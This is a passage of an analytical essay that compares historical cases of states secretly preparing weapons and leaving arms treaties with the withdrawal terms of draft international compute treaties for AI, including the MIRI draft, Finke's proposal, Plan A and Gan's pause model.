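| North Korea | Some years before 1992, with later uranium work | Plutonium for perhaps one or two weapons | That some plutonium was missing, but not how much |
| Iran | Until late 2003, unknown since June 2025 | A declared stock of highly enriched uranium | The size of the stock in June 2025, but not where it is now |
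| Soviet biological weapons | About 20 years, to 1992 | Complete weapons and reserve factories | Little before a defection in 1989 |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | From the mid-2000s | Almost 100 deployed missiles | Enough for an American complaint in 2013 |
| US missile defence | None | A site in Alaska | The plans and dates |
| Finland's landmines | None | Nothing before exit | The plans |

The next table covers the exits. The remaining-time column counts from the announcement, and the column after it counts from the day the state considered itself free of the treaty.

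| Case | Notice due / given | Remaining time | From exit to usable capability | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | No exit clause / none | 3 months to the first submarine | 3 months | Condemnation, then a naval agreement with Britain |
| Japan | 24 months / 24 months | 84 months | 60 months | A new treaty without Japan, later a bigger American navy |
| North Korea | 3 months / 1 day | Under 6 months to separated plutonium, 45 to a test | The same | No UN sanctions until the 2006 test |
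| Iran | 3 months / none so far | Unknown | Has not left | Sanctions and two attacks while still a member |
| Soviet biological weapons | 3 months / none | None | Never left | Private protests |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | 6 months / none by Russia | None | Already deployed | American suspension and withdrawal |
| US missile defence | 6 months / 6 months | 31 months | 25 months | Russia disowned START II |
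| Finland's landmines | 6 months / 6 months | About 30 months, as planned | About 24 months, as planned | Statements of regret |

Only Germany's first submarines and North Korea's plutonium were ready within six months of an announcement. Secret work explains this speed only in Germany's case, because North Korea's plutonium came from declared fuel.

### What a state can hide

Germany could hide the early stages of rearmament much more easily than an army of 240,000 men. A design office, a flying school and a few prototype tanks needed little money and few people, and Germany could put some of these projects abroad.

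In IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017), the political scientist Vipin Narang argues that the pressure to hide a weapons programme also makes it less efficient and gives other countries time to detect it. For example, hardly anyone could check Captain Lohmann's accounts for the German navy's secret funds, so money for submarines ended up in a film company.

But large-scale production can sometimes be hidden. The Soviet Union had dozens of biological weapons sites, and other governments knew little about them until a scientist defected. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a capability is harder to monitor if it is small, quick to produce, spread over many sites or similar to something civilian. A germ factory can pass for a civilian factory, but an infantry division can't pass for anything civilian. *Dual Use Deception* describes the fear that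 a rival will exploit peaceful technology to "cheat in plain sight". The Soviet Union had little reason to leave the treaty because it could finish its weapons while still a member.

Leaving a treaty doesn't always end the secrecy. Japan kept the *Yamato* secret even after it was free of the naval treaties, because it wanted to stop its rivals from building ships as large.

### When to stop hiding

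Suppose a state needs 12 more months to finish its work at full speed. In secret it works at half speed, and each month there is a 3 percent chance that others discover the work and stop it. If it leaves the treaty, it can work at full speed, but the others will start to respond at once. The safest plan is to hide until the remaining work would take no longer at full speed than their response, and then leave.

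| Time others need to stop the state | Secret work before it leaves | Chance of discovery before it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | None | 0% |
| 8 months | 8 months | 22% |
| 4 months | 16 months | 39% |
| They can act at once | 24 months, to the end | 52% |

If the other states need eight months to respond, leaving the treaty at the right moment cuts the state's risk from 52 to 22 percent. If they can respond faster, the state has to hide its work for longer, which gives them a better chance of catching it. In practice, the chance of discovery probably rises as the work grows, which would favour leaving earlier.

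None of the four main cases clearly fits this calculation. Germany comes closest, since its army had grown too large to hide by 1935. But the French had been able to see that for more than a year, and Hitler seems to have waited for the Saar vote instead. North Korea announced its withdrawal both times after others had confronted it over undeclared nuclear work. In Japan, opponents of the treaties had gained control of naval policy. Iran's parliament took up bills to withdraw after two rounds of attacks.

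The timing of the exits therefore depended more on politics and exposure than on how far the secret work had progressed. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs distinguish a state's willingness to acquire nuclear weapons from its opportunity. The German army had been willing to rearm since the early 1920s but did not have the opportunity until much later.

### Narang's account of hiding

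*Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang 2017) identifies four ways to pursue nuclear weapons. A state can sprint for them openly, hide the work, pursue them under the protection of a major power, or hedge by developing some of the technology without building a weapon.

Narang later turned this into a series of questions, which Shaw (2022) sets out in order in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*. A state hedges if it faces no acute threat, if a great power has formally promised to defend it, or if its own politicians disagree about building a bomb. Otherwise it tries to build one. It sprints if it is too strong for others to stop, works under protection if a major power finds it useful enough to tolerate the programme, and has to hide if it has neither advantage.

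States that try to build the bomb in secret usually fail. In *Seeking The Bomb*, Narang counts ten that tried, and only South Africa succeeded, according to Switzer (2024). Israel bombed Syria's hidden reactor in 2007. Narang says in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* that Syria was then within weeks of finishing it.

Narang's questions were meant for nuclear weapons, but they work fairly well for Germany. In the 1920s Germany was weak and had no protector, so it rearmed in secret. By 1935 it no longer expected anyone to stop it, so it could arm openly. Its strength had changed less than this suggests, because the French army was still stronger, but other governments were unlikely to use their strength against it.

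North Korea is harder to classify. Narang calls it a protected state and says it could not have built its weapons without China. In 2003 China helped block even a critical statement by the Security Council, which supports this view. But North Korea also hid plutonium from inspectors before 1992, so a single label doesn't cover everything it did. Shaw is also surprised that Narang pays so little attention to the Agreed Framework, which froze North Korea's plutonium production.

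Narang classes Iran as a hedger and credits the 2015 nuclear agreement with moving it back from hiding. His theory would attribute Iran's restraint to its divided politics, and Iranian politicians do disagree openly about leaving the treaty. Hedging has brought Iran more instability than influence abroad, both of which *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* identifies as possible effects of being able to build a bomb.

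Narang reports that the model correctly predicts over 85 percent of historical cases, but he developed the theory by studying those cases, so the figure is weaker evidence than a test on new cases would be. Switzer calls the model a heuristic and not a testable statistical model, partly because its first question is circular. That question is whether a state faces a threat, and states usually want nuclear weapons because they feel threatened.

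### The danger of an attack before the work is finished

A state that leaves a treaty before it has the weapon gives its enemies a reason to attack before the weapon is finished. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that if others can see a state's decision to arm, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming and peace prevails. If they can't see it, the state may hope to finish the weapon before they find out, and they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

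The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits the second half of this argument, since Iraq turned out to have no such weapons. The first half has less support. North Korea openly broke the seals on its fuel rods, and Germany tripled its army while French intelligence watched. Being observed did not deter either state, because neither expected the others to go to war over it. Iran does not fully fit the argument either. When Israel attacked in June 2025, inspectors could still account for Iran's declared uranium, and they lost track of it because of the attack and what followed.

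Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, add the passage of time. In their model, one state works on a nuclear weapon while another watches with imperfect information and attacks only when the weapon seems nearly finished. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the watching state finds out. The result may be a surprise bomb, a crisis over suspected progress or a war started by mistake. Once the first state has the weapon, the other offers it better terms instead of going to war.

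This puts most of the danger in the last stretch of the work, which a state on the hybrid route finishes after announcing its exit. The announcement may itself convince others that the bomb is close. Germany and North Korea got through this stretch without being attacked. Under the model, one possible reason in North Korea's case is that it may already have had a weapon or two.

Bas and Coe also find that better monitoring may encourage nuclear programmes. The likely reason is that a government with good information has less need to attack early, so the programme can get further. The United States similarly tolerated North Korea's fuel rods at Yongbyon partly because inspectors could see them.

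Waiting can also benefit a state that wants a deal. In separate work on nonproliferation agreements, Bas and Coe argue that governments tend to make them when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, but not in between. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early offer. North Korea was promised two large reactors only after it had unloaded enough fuel for several bombs. Germany left the disarmament talks in 1933, and in 1935 Britain accepted a German fleet far larger than Versailles allowed. Both cases show why a threat to leave can win better terms after some preparation, though neither proves that the government planned it this way.

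### Why states refuse inspections that would catch preparation

Better inspections would seem to be the obvious answer to secret preparation. Coe and Vaynman explain why states so often refuse them. In their model, one state could arm and another monitors it under a deal. The state that could arm will not cheat secretly if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together gain from the deal compared with punishment, and k is the cost of a period's work. W is what the state expects from a conflict once armed, V is what it gets if punished, and δ is the weight it gives to the next period. The left side is the reward the state risks losing, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

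With S = 10, W − V = 30, k = 1 and δ close to 1, monitoring has to catch unfinished work about 11 percent of the time if a period's work has a 10 percent chance of success, and about 38 percent of the time if the chance is 20 percent. Preparation that a treaty allows therefore makes the treaty harder to police, since a state with finished plans can succeed more quickly once it starts to cheat.

More intrusive inspections would raise τ, but inspectors also see things that would help the other side in a war. If they learn too much, the other side may prefer to attack, so the inspected state has reason to keep them out. It may also admit them at first, then expel them and arm openly. This brings immediate punishment, but the state is no longer exposed to inspection by then.

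The model treats secret cheating and open arming as alternatives, and it assumes that a period of unsuccessful secret work brings the state no closer to the weapon. It therefore leaves out the advantage of hiding first and leaving later, which is the progress made in secret. Bas and Coe's model fits this strategy better because it lets a programme make progress over time.

Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence is strong. Between the wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The United States feared that Japanese inspectors would learn about its defences in the Philippines. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials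 took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

The work that is easiest to hide is also the hardest to inspect without exposing legal military secrets. To catch Japan's battleship plans, inspectors would have had to go through the navy's design offices, where they would also have seen the plans of its legal ships. Watching a shipyard reveals much less about those ships. The INF Treaty's negotiators found a way around a similar problem. The United States had proposed inspections at any time and place, then decided that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed to inspect a single missile factory, using a sensor that identified banned missiles without revealing the details of permitted ones.

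Iran now faces this problem in an extreme form. Vaynman (2017), in *Is the U.S. about to 'cheat' on the Iran nuclear deal?*, pointed out that visits to all Iranian military sites would help verify the 2015 agreement but would also reveal targets for an attack. After two rounds of bombing, Iran has a genuine security reason to keep inspectors away from its uranium. A state secretly preparing a weapon would give the same reason, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference.

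Coe and Vaynman are less convincing on the naval treaties, which they say needed no inspectors because spies could easily watch large warships. Japan's *Mogami* cruisers went well over their announced tonnage without American officers noticing, although the British Admiralty had believed in 1932 that any "large excess would be readily detected". The theory explains what the negotiators thought they could detect, but the negotiators were too optimistic.

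### Differences between the cases

The Allies imposed Germany's limits, so they could send in inspectors without regard for Germany's security. But the limits also gave Germany a grievance that many people in Britain shared, which weakened enforcement. Japan also resented its ratio, which it had accepted in a negotiation, but it waited out the notice period.

Whether a state was in a hurry seems to have mattered more than whether its treaty had a withdrawal clause. Japan, the United States and Finland gave full notice, and each needed about 30 months or more to finish. Germany had no clause to follow, North Korea cut its notice to a day, and both had something usable within six months. This contrast holds only if North Korea's remaining time is measured to that point rather than to its first test. The three states that gave full notice also had little or nothing unlawful to finish, and that,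 rather than a lack of hurry, may be why they followed the rules.

Great powers could leave a treaty with less fear of attack. Nobody seriously considered bombing Japanese shipyards in 1937 or American silos in 2002. Smaller states run a greater risk, even while they remain in a treaty. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes, and many of the programmes struck were under IAEA safeguards. North Korea escaped attack, but it had China's protection and had threatened war over sanctions.

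Perhaps the most important difference between the cases is whether the treaty allowed the preparation. Japan could lawfully design its battleships, as North Korea could store its fuel rods under seal and the United States could clear ground in Alaska. Even strict compliance would have left these states with part of the work done. Germany, by contrast, gained its head start in submarines by breaking or evading the treaty. Better detection might have reduced that head start, but it would have done little about the others.

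### What so few cases cannot show

Four main cases are too few to separate these influences. Germany and Japan differed in their treaties, weapons and legal rights, so nobody can say how much of the difference in their behaviour came from Japan's two-year notice clause.

The selection of cases is also biased, because historians know only about secret programmes that someone exposed or the state later admitted. A state that prepared in secret and then decided not to leave may have left no trace, yet it would be the best evidence that a treaty's penalties work. Shaw makes a related criticism of Narang, who studied only states that had considered nuclear weapons, a sample that can't explain why most countries never did.

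Narang's success rates do not measure the odds of getting away with leaving a treaty. Of the ten countries in that count that acquired nuclear weapons, only North Korea developed them while bound by the NPT not to build them. South Africa, the one successful hider, joined the treaty after dismantling its weapons, so it had no treaty to leave while it was building them.

Evidence about motives is uneven too. The Allies captured German records after the war, but the evidence for North Korea and Iran is mostly official statements and the judgments of their opponents. It is therefore easier to show what these two states did than why they did it at a particular moment.

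No state in these cases was both close to finishing a forbidden weapon and subject to a long notice period. Japan had to wait two years but needed seven to finish its ship. North Korea needed less than six months to extract its plutonium, but its treaty required only three months' notice. The cases therefore can't show whether a state with a few months of work left would wait out a year's notice or ignore it.

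## What draft compute treaties say about leaving

A compute treaty would limit the computing power that governments and companies may use to train AI systems. None exists, and the drafts discussed here come from researchers, not governments. They differ sharply on how a member should leave. Under one draft, a departing member would give up its AI chips over twelve months. Another would let it leave after four months and keep everything it owns. A third would give the departing member's main rival the means to switch off that member's newer chips.

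### Counting chips

A compute treaty would cap the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a training run. With a given training method, more operations generally produce a more capable system, so the cap also roughly limits capability.

Such a cap is easier to check than most limits on software because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialized chips that few companies can make. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

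Large data centres are also hard to hide. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, draws about 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how the research institute Epoch AI already maps American data centres from satellite images and building permits. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with the computing performance of 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

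Sales records would help inspectors find the smaller sites. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the United States and China could together trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. A developer could in principle spread training over many small sites, but Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful distributed run at about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model. All these figures are estimates of what inspectors could do, and nobody has tested them in a real count.

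### The limits in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a complete draft treaty in November 2025, though they acknowledge that the political will to adopt it is missing. MIRI wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every mental task.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
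| Further training of an existing system with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Other training with more than 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only at declared, monitored sites |

The ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the current frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. Sixteen H100 GPUs, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

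Members would declare their larger chip clusters within 120 days. They could keep using the chips to run existing AI systems, with inspectors present. The United States and China would form the executive council, which could add members later but would decide by consensus.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a state leaving the treaty could train the same system with less than half a percent of the computing power it would have needed at the start. If a treaty capped only FLOP, a fast exit would therefore become easier every year.

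### Twelve months to give up the chips

Article XV of the MIRI draft borrows the NPT's grounds for withdrawal, which are extraordinary events that jeopardize a state's supreme interests. A departing member must give the treaty's technical body twelve months' notice, four times what the NPT requires.

Unlike the NPT's withdrawal clause, the draft does not require a departing state to say what the extraordinary events were or to notify the UN Security Council. This is a little surprising, since the NPT's negotiators added both requirements to make it easier for others to respond to an exit.

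The duties during the notice period are much heavier than the NPT's. The departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI systems after it leaves. It must either move all its covered chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the executive council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues write that these requirements go further than any they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

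The exit clause in the MIRI draft most closely resembles the old proposal that a state leaving the NPT should give up the nuclear equipment it had obtained as a member. The clause extends this idea to chips and machines the state made for itself. A state that followed the rules would have to give up the hardware for training large AI systems before it regained the legal right to train them.

The draft does not explain how this would work if the departing state were the United States or China. Article XV does not take away the departing state's seat on the executive council during the notice period. The council acts by consensus, so a departing China could refuse to approve any destination for its own chips. It could also block challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected secret sites), which need consensus too. Inspectors would still have continuous access to declared sites.

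### Limiting what a member could leave with

Other articles are meant to leave a departing state with little to build on, even if it keeps its hardware. Article VI lets the executive council cap the world's annual production of AI chips. The cap would allow for replacing old chips and for modest growth, but would prevent members from building up stocks that shorten the time to a dangerous system after withdrawal, which corresponds to the "remaining time" in the historical cases.

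The draft gives no figure for the cap, and the council does not have to impose one. Either the United States or China could block a cap by withholding consent, and both would have commercial reasons to do so.

The rules are stricter for chip-making equipment than for chips. Members could buy chips from each other with a presumption of approval, but the council would have to agree to every sale of chip-making machines, taking into account the risk that the buyer might later withdraw. Chips usually last only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer. Scher and colleagues are especially worried about a country that joins the treaty, builds a chip industry as a member and then leaves. NPT members have the same worry about reactors and enrichment plants.

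Scher and colleagues also considered requiring states to destroy existing chips and close the factories that make them. A state that left would then have to rebuild the whole industry, which they think could take a decade or more and would be easy to detect. They decided against it because the world would lose today's AI systems and because they believe inspectors can keep track of chips. But they admit that if the chips remain, a state that left could build a dangerous system too quickly.

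### Force against former members

Former partners could still act against a state that left the treaty. Article XII allows members to take "protective actions" against any state, inside or outside the treaty, if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence in violation of the limits. These actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, members would have to try sanctions and similar measures first. Under Article XV, all this continues to apply to a state that has withdrawn.

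The draft bases the right to use force on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. This is a very broad reading, because Article 51 refers to an armed attack and a training run is not one. Members would promise not to retaliate against a protective action that followed the rules. A former member would no longer be bound by that promise and could treat a strike on its data centres as an act of war.

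The precedents are mixed. Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea to show that a state can face penalties after leaving a treaty, but those sanctions came nearly four years after it announced its withdrawal, and the draft's commentary notes that they did not stop the weapons programme. They also cite the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The attacks are better evidence that governments will use force over a forbidden technology, but Iran was still a member of the NPT, and inspectors lost track of its uranium afterwards.

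Scher and colleagues argue that putting the threat in writing makes states easier to deter, because they know exactly what would provoke an attack, and that written conditions may also limit misuse. The draft requires the attacker to state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and forbids using a protective action to take territory or change a government.

Members would also have something to lose by leaving. The draft has a presumption against selling AI chips to non-members and allows large clusters only under the treaty's supervision. A state considering withdrawal would have to weigh the forbidden systems it hoped to build against the permitted ones its economy already used.

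### The authors' doubts and a second draft

Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the treaty needs barriers to withdrawal, but concede that these are hard to build in practice, citing North Korea as an example. One reader doubted that a coalition could police states that never signed, found the withdrawal terms underdeveloped, and wanted more explicit penalties. In reply, one author admitted to having little confidence in the specifics of the withdrawal terms and expected governments to negotiate heavily over them.

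The draft treaty lists what a departing state must do within twelve months but sets no intermediate deadlines. A state could cooperate for eleven months, keep its best chips until last and then refuse to hand them over. The response under the treaty would then be the same as for any other violation, sanctions followed by force.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the companion to the 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains almost the same withdrawal article. A state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice, remove or disable the hardware, and remain subject to protective actions. The drafters acknowledge in the annotations that they are "not well-versed in international law".

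The drafts differ mainly in who decides. Under the companion draft, a council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states can order a challenge inspection by majority vote, so a departing great power could not block one alone. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China a veto each, perhaps because they might be less willing to join without one. The companion draft also includes no power to cap chip production, so it does less to limit how much hardware a member could have when it gives notice.

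### Finke's case for four months

Finke recommends a notice period of only four months so that a member can leave in time if a country outside the treaty is catching up. The MIRI draft, by contrast, is meant to stop a departing member from building a dangerous system.

His agreement would include China and the members of NATO, while a few countries with weaker but still significant AI capabilities stay outside. One of these outsiders obtains enough chips to train a system at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The treaty's members want to stay ahead, so they need to be free of the limit before the outsider overtakes them.

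The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. The fastest planned for a gigawatt site, which would use about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, is twelve months. Finke chooses the shorter time for the notice period. Suppose the outsider starts building on 1 January and a member gives notice the same day. With four months' notice, the member is free of the treaty on 1 May, just as the data centre opens. With twelve months' notice, the member would remain bound for another eight months while the outsider trained its system.

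Four months leaves no margin if the member notices the construction late, although the outsider would still need time for training. Finke also assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing power. He acknowledges that this could change if governments monitored chips on a large scale. The MIRI draft assumes such monitoring and provides for export controls, sanctions and finally force against the outsider. If these measures worked, members would have much less need to leave quickly.

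The argument also depends on how high the limit is. Finke assumes a limit close to what a single large American data centre contributes to a current leading training run. The MIRI limit is far lower. If 16 H100s can reach it in two years, about 100 could reach it in four months, and an outsider could fit those into an existing building. Finke notes that construction could be quicker at a smaller scale. His reasoning would support a notice period much shorter than four months for the MIRI limit, and perhaps none.

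Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing leading AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputed exits from the NPT and the ABM Treaty. The Washington treaty fits his argument poorly, since it had a withdrawal clause and ended because Japan used it.

Finke suggests that if an outsider did catch up, members might be able to leave even without a clause allowing it, under the general rule on a fundamental change of circumstances. This is doubtful, because the rule covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who had read Finke's paper would find it hard to argue that they had not foreseen this one.

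A clause based on extraordinary events is a poor way to decide when limits should end, judging by Finke's criteria. He rates it low on the criterion he ranks highest, accuracy, meaning how well it tracks whether the risks from AI have fallen. He rates it high on preserving national sovereignty, which he ranks second. He thinks sovereignty matters because states probably prefer agreements with a plausible way out and are more likely to violate one that leaves them too little freedom.

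The clause would be one of two ways out. Finke's agreement would also end after five years unless its members agreed to a two-year extension or accepted a new organization's proposed conditions for relaxing the limit. He sees a risk that companies confident that the agreement would end would spend its last months preparing to expand. Japan lawfully made such preparations when it designed the *Yamato* before the naval treaties expired. Finke suggests that the limits might have to be amended to cover these preparations, which would make the limits harder to enforce.

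Finke's recommendation does not require a departing member to surrender its chips. Such a duty would defeat the recommendation's purpose, because a member that left to stay ahead of an outsider would need its hardware more than ever. Under the MIRI draft, the same member would lose that hardware and end up weaker than if it had stayed. The two proposals are hard to combine because a state leaving to protect itself and a state leaving to finish forbidden work would both cite extraordinary events, and their withdrawal letters could be identical.

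### Plan A and the rival's off switch

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

Plan A would slow AI development without stopping it. Companies would keep adding computing power, publish their research on training and alignment, and reach similar levels of capability in several countries. Because of this openness, a state that left the deal after ten years would have far more to work with than one that left after one year. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an essay from the AI research group Forethought, warns that if the deal collapsed, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if the deal had never been tried.

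*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan under which the United States and China would lose the computing power added since the deal began if it broke down. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's new chips. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia, which borders China, and China could build its own in Canada, which borders the United States. Each government could then destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's territory. The plan's supporters call this mutually assured compute destruction.

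A kill switch would let the other side act as soon as it saw a violation, whatever notice the treaty required. This would address a weakness of the freeze at Yongbyon, where seals and cameras could alert other governments but could not stop North Korea.

The MIRI draft mentions both methods as options for parties worried about withdrawal, along with chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Its exit terms don't require any of them, though its verification article would allow remote deactivation. One reason for caution is that the technology isn't ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure controls on chips would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that estimate was published.

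That estimate also assumes the owner might tamper with the controls in secret but would face serious consequences if caught. A state that had openly left the agreement would no longer have to worry about being caught and could take its chips apart in its own laboratories. A kill switch meant for withdrawal would therefore have to be harder to defeat than one meant to deter secret cheating, and the rival would have to use it quickly.

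Data centres in third countries avoid this technical problem but create a political one. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats the host countries as a strategic convenience. Those countries, like Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, have their own interests and would bargain over sovereignty, security guarantees and access to technology. He also doubts that governments could go from immature prototypes to near-total accounting of the world's chips in the scenario's timeline of about three years. Canada and Mongolia would have particular reason to hesitate, because the data centres they agreed to host would be the first targets if the deal failed.

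Even a working kill switch would reverse only part of the gains. In Plan A, companies publish their new training methods, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that a defector could adopt all the banned methods almost at once. Destroying chips would not erase knowledge of those methods, so a state that still had its pre-deal chips could use them with much better methods than it had when it signed.

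How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI development would be without a deal. Forethought argues that if an uncontrolled race were already 99 percent likely to end in extinction, speeding it up could hardly make things worse. If the risk were nearer 10 percent, and a shortage of computing power would otherwise have kept progress gradual, a failed deal could do great harm.

### The exit terms compared

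| Proposal | Notice | Duties before exit | Consequences after exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | 12 months | Help inspectors certify that it cannot build dangerous AI, and remove or disable large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | Presumption against chip sales from members, and possible sanctions, sabotage or attack if it works towards superintelligence |
| Companion draft (If Anyone Builds It) | 12 months | The same, under an agency overseen by a 15-state council | The same |
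| Finke | 4 months | Keep to the training limit | Free to train above the limit, with its chips intact |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Shut-off works without notice | Rival holds kill switches for new chips, or new data centres are in third countries | Loss of the computing power added since the deal began |

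## A compute treaty put to the test: would notice periods help?

The draft compute treaties require twelve months' notice of withdrawal, four months' notice, or none. If a state has already been working in secret, the value of notice depends on how much time the others have left when they learn that it is leaving. Two calculations give a rough estimate of that time. One uses a model of how fast a rival could catch up during a pause in AI development, and the other uses the number of chips a state might have when it leaves. Both rest on uncertain assumptions, so the results are better for comparing rules than for predicting dates.

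### Gan's model of a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop making their AI systems more capable while continuing safety research. The leader starts six months ahead, close to the actual American lead over China, which Finke puts at about seven months.

If the follower cheats, it advances through its own research and by picking up methods the leader has already developed. Copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. In the simplest version of the model, the follower catches up with a leader that has stopped after

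ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months

G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of that gap that copying closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. If copying supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress at the start, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead, or 12 months for a six-month lead.

In the full model, computing power also grows during the pause, doubling every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. Neither country's AI improves while both comply, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips to cheat with. A later start therefore shortens the response window, the time between the start of a secret advance and the day the leader's action would come too late.

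| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed to deter cheating (findings per month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 |

The last column comes from a game between the two governments. Each gets 2.5 units of value if both comply, 1.0 from an open race, and 3.2 from a secret advance that the other doesn't answer in time. If inspectors discover the advance in time, the other side restarts its own programme and both end up in the race. With m as the average number of findings per month and w as the window, cheating doesn't pay if

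m × w ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383

Monitoring at rate m costs each government 27m units. Neither will accept a cost above the 1.5 units it gains by avoiding a race, so m can be at most about 0.056. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.89 months long. The window becomes shorter than that in month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

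Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and the result is sensitive to them. The agreement could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but it could not start if monitoring cost twice as much. The standard of deterrence is also modest, since inspectors need only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time at the start of the pause. A government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

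The 12-month window may be too generous. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In Gan's model, a follower that relies entirely on its own research also takes six months to catch up, and one with as much computing power as the leader takes 4.4. Both are below 6.89 months, so no agreement would be workable at the baseline cost of monitoring.

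However, the model treats a rival catching up as a decisive loss for the leader. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause still reaches the most advanced level first. The window therefore matters mainly if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a military confrontation.

### What five months of secret work would leave

The next step goes beyond Gan's paper, which does not apply the model to withdrawal clauses. Suppose the follower starts its secret advance s months before giving notice, and nothing else reveals it. If the others need r months to respond, they are in time only if

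s + r < w

This condition does not depend on the length of the notice period, which would matter only if the follower stopped work during it. The table is based on a follower that has worked in secret for five months and keeps working during the notice period.

| When the secret work starts | Response window | Time left when notice arrives |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12 months | 7 months |
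| After one year | 8.61 months | 3.61 months |
| After two years | 5.74 months | 0.74 months |

The last column is the same whether the treaty requires four months' notice, twelve months' or none. After one year, the time left is shorter than the roughly four months it has taken to build a leading data centre at the fastest. After two years it is about three weeks, which is enough for a response that governments have prepared in advance but probably not for one they still have to negotiate.

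A notice period can even hurt the other members if it binds them too. In Gan's model, any delay before the leader restarts shortens the time the agreement stays workable. A one-month delay moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. By the same reasoning, a leader that had to give four months' notice before restarting could rely on the agreement only until about month four, and one that had to give twelve months' notice could never rely on it. A compute treaty would therefore need to let members suspend their obligations immediately after a violation, as the United States did with the INF Treaty.

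The window shrinks because both countries keep adding chips. A cap on chip production, which the MIRI draft allows but does not require, would slow the shrinking, and stopping chip growth entirely would keep the window constant. That would help the other parties more than any change to the notice period.

### Whether frightened governments would cheat

A government that signs such a treaty because it fears advanced AI might be too afraid to build it in secret. Gan's payoffs partly support this. Gan assumes a 20 percent risk of catastrophe if one country advances alone. If a government put that risk above 34 percent and everything else stayed the same, it would do better by complying, even without inspectors.

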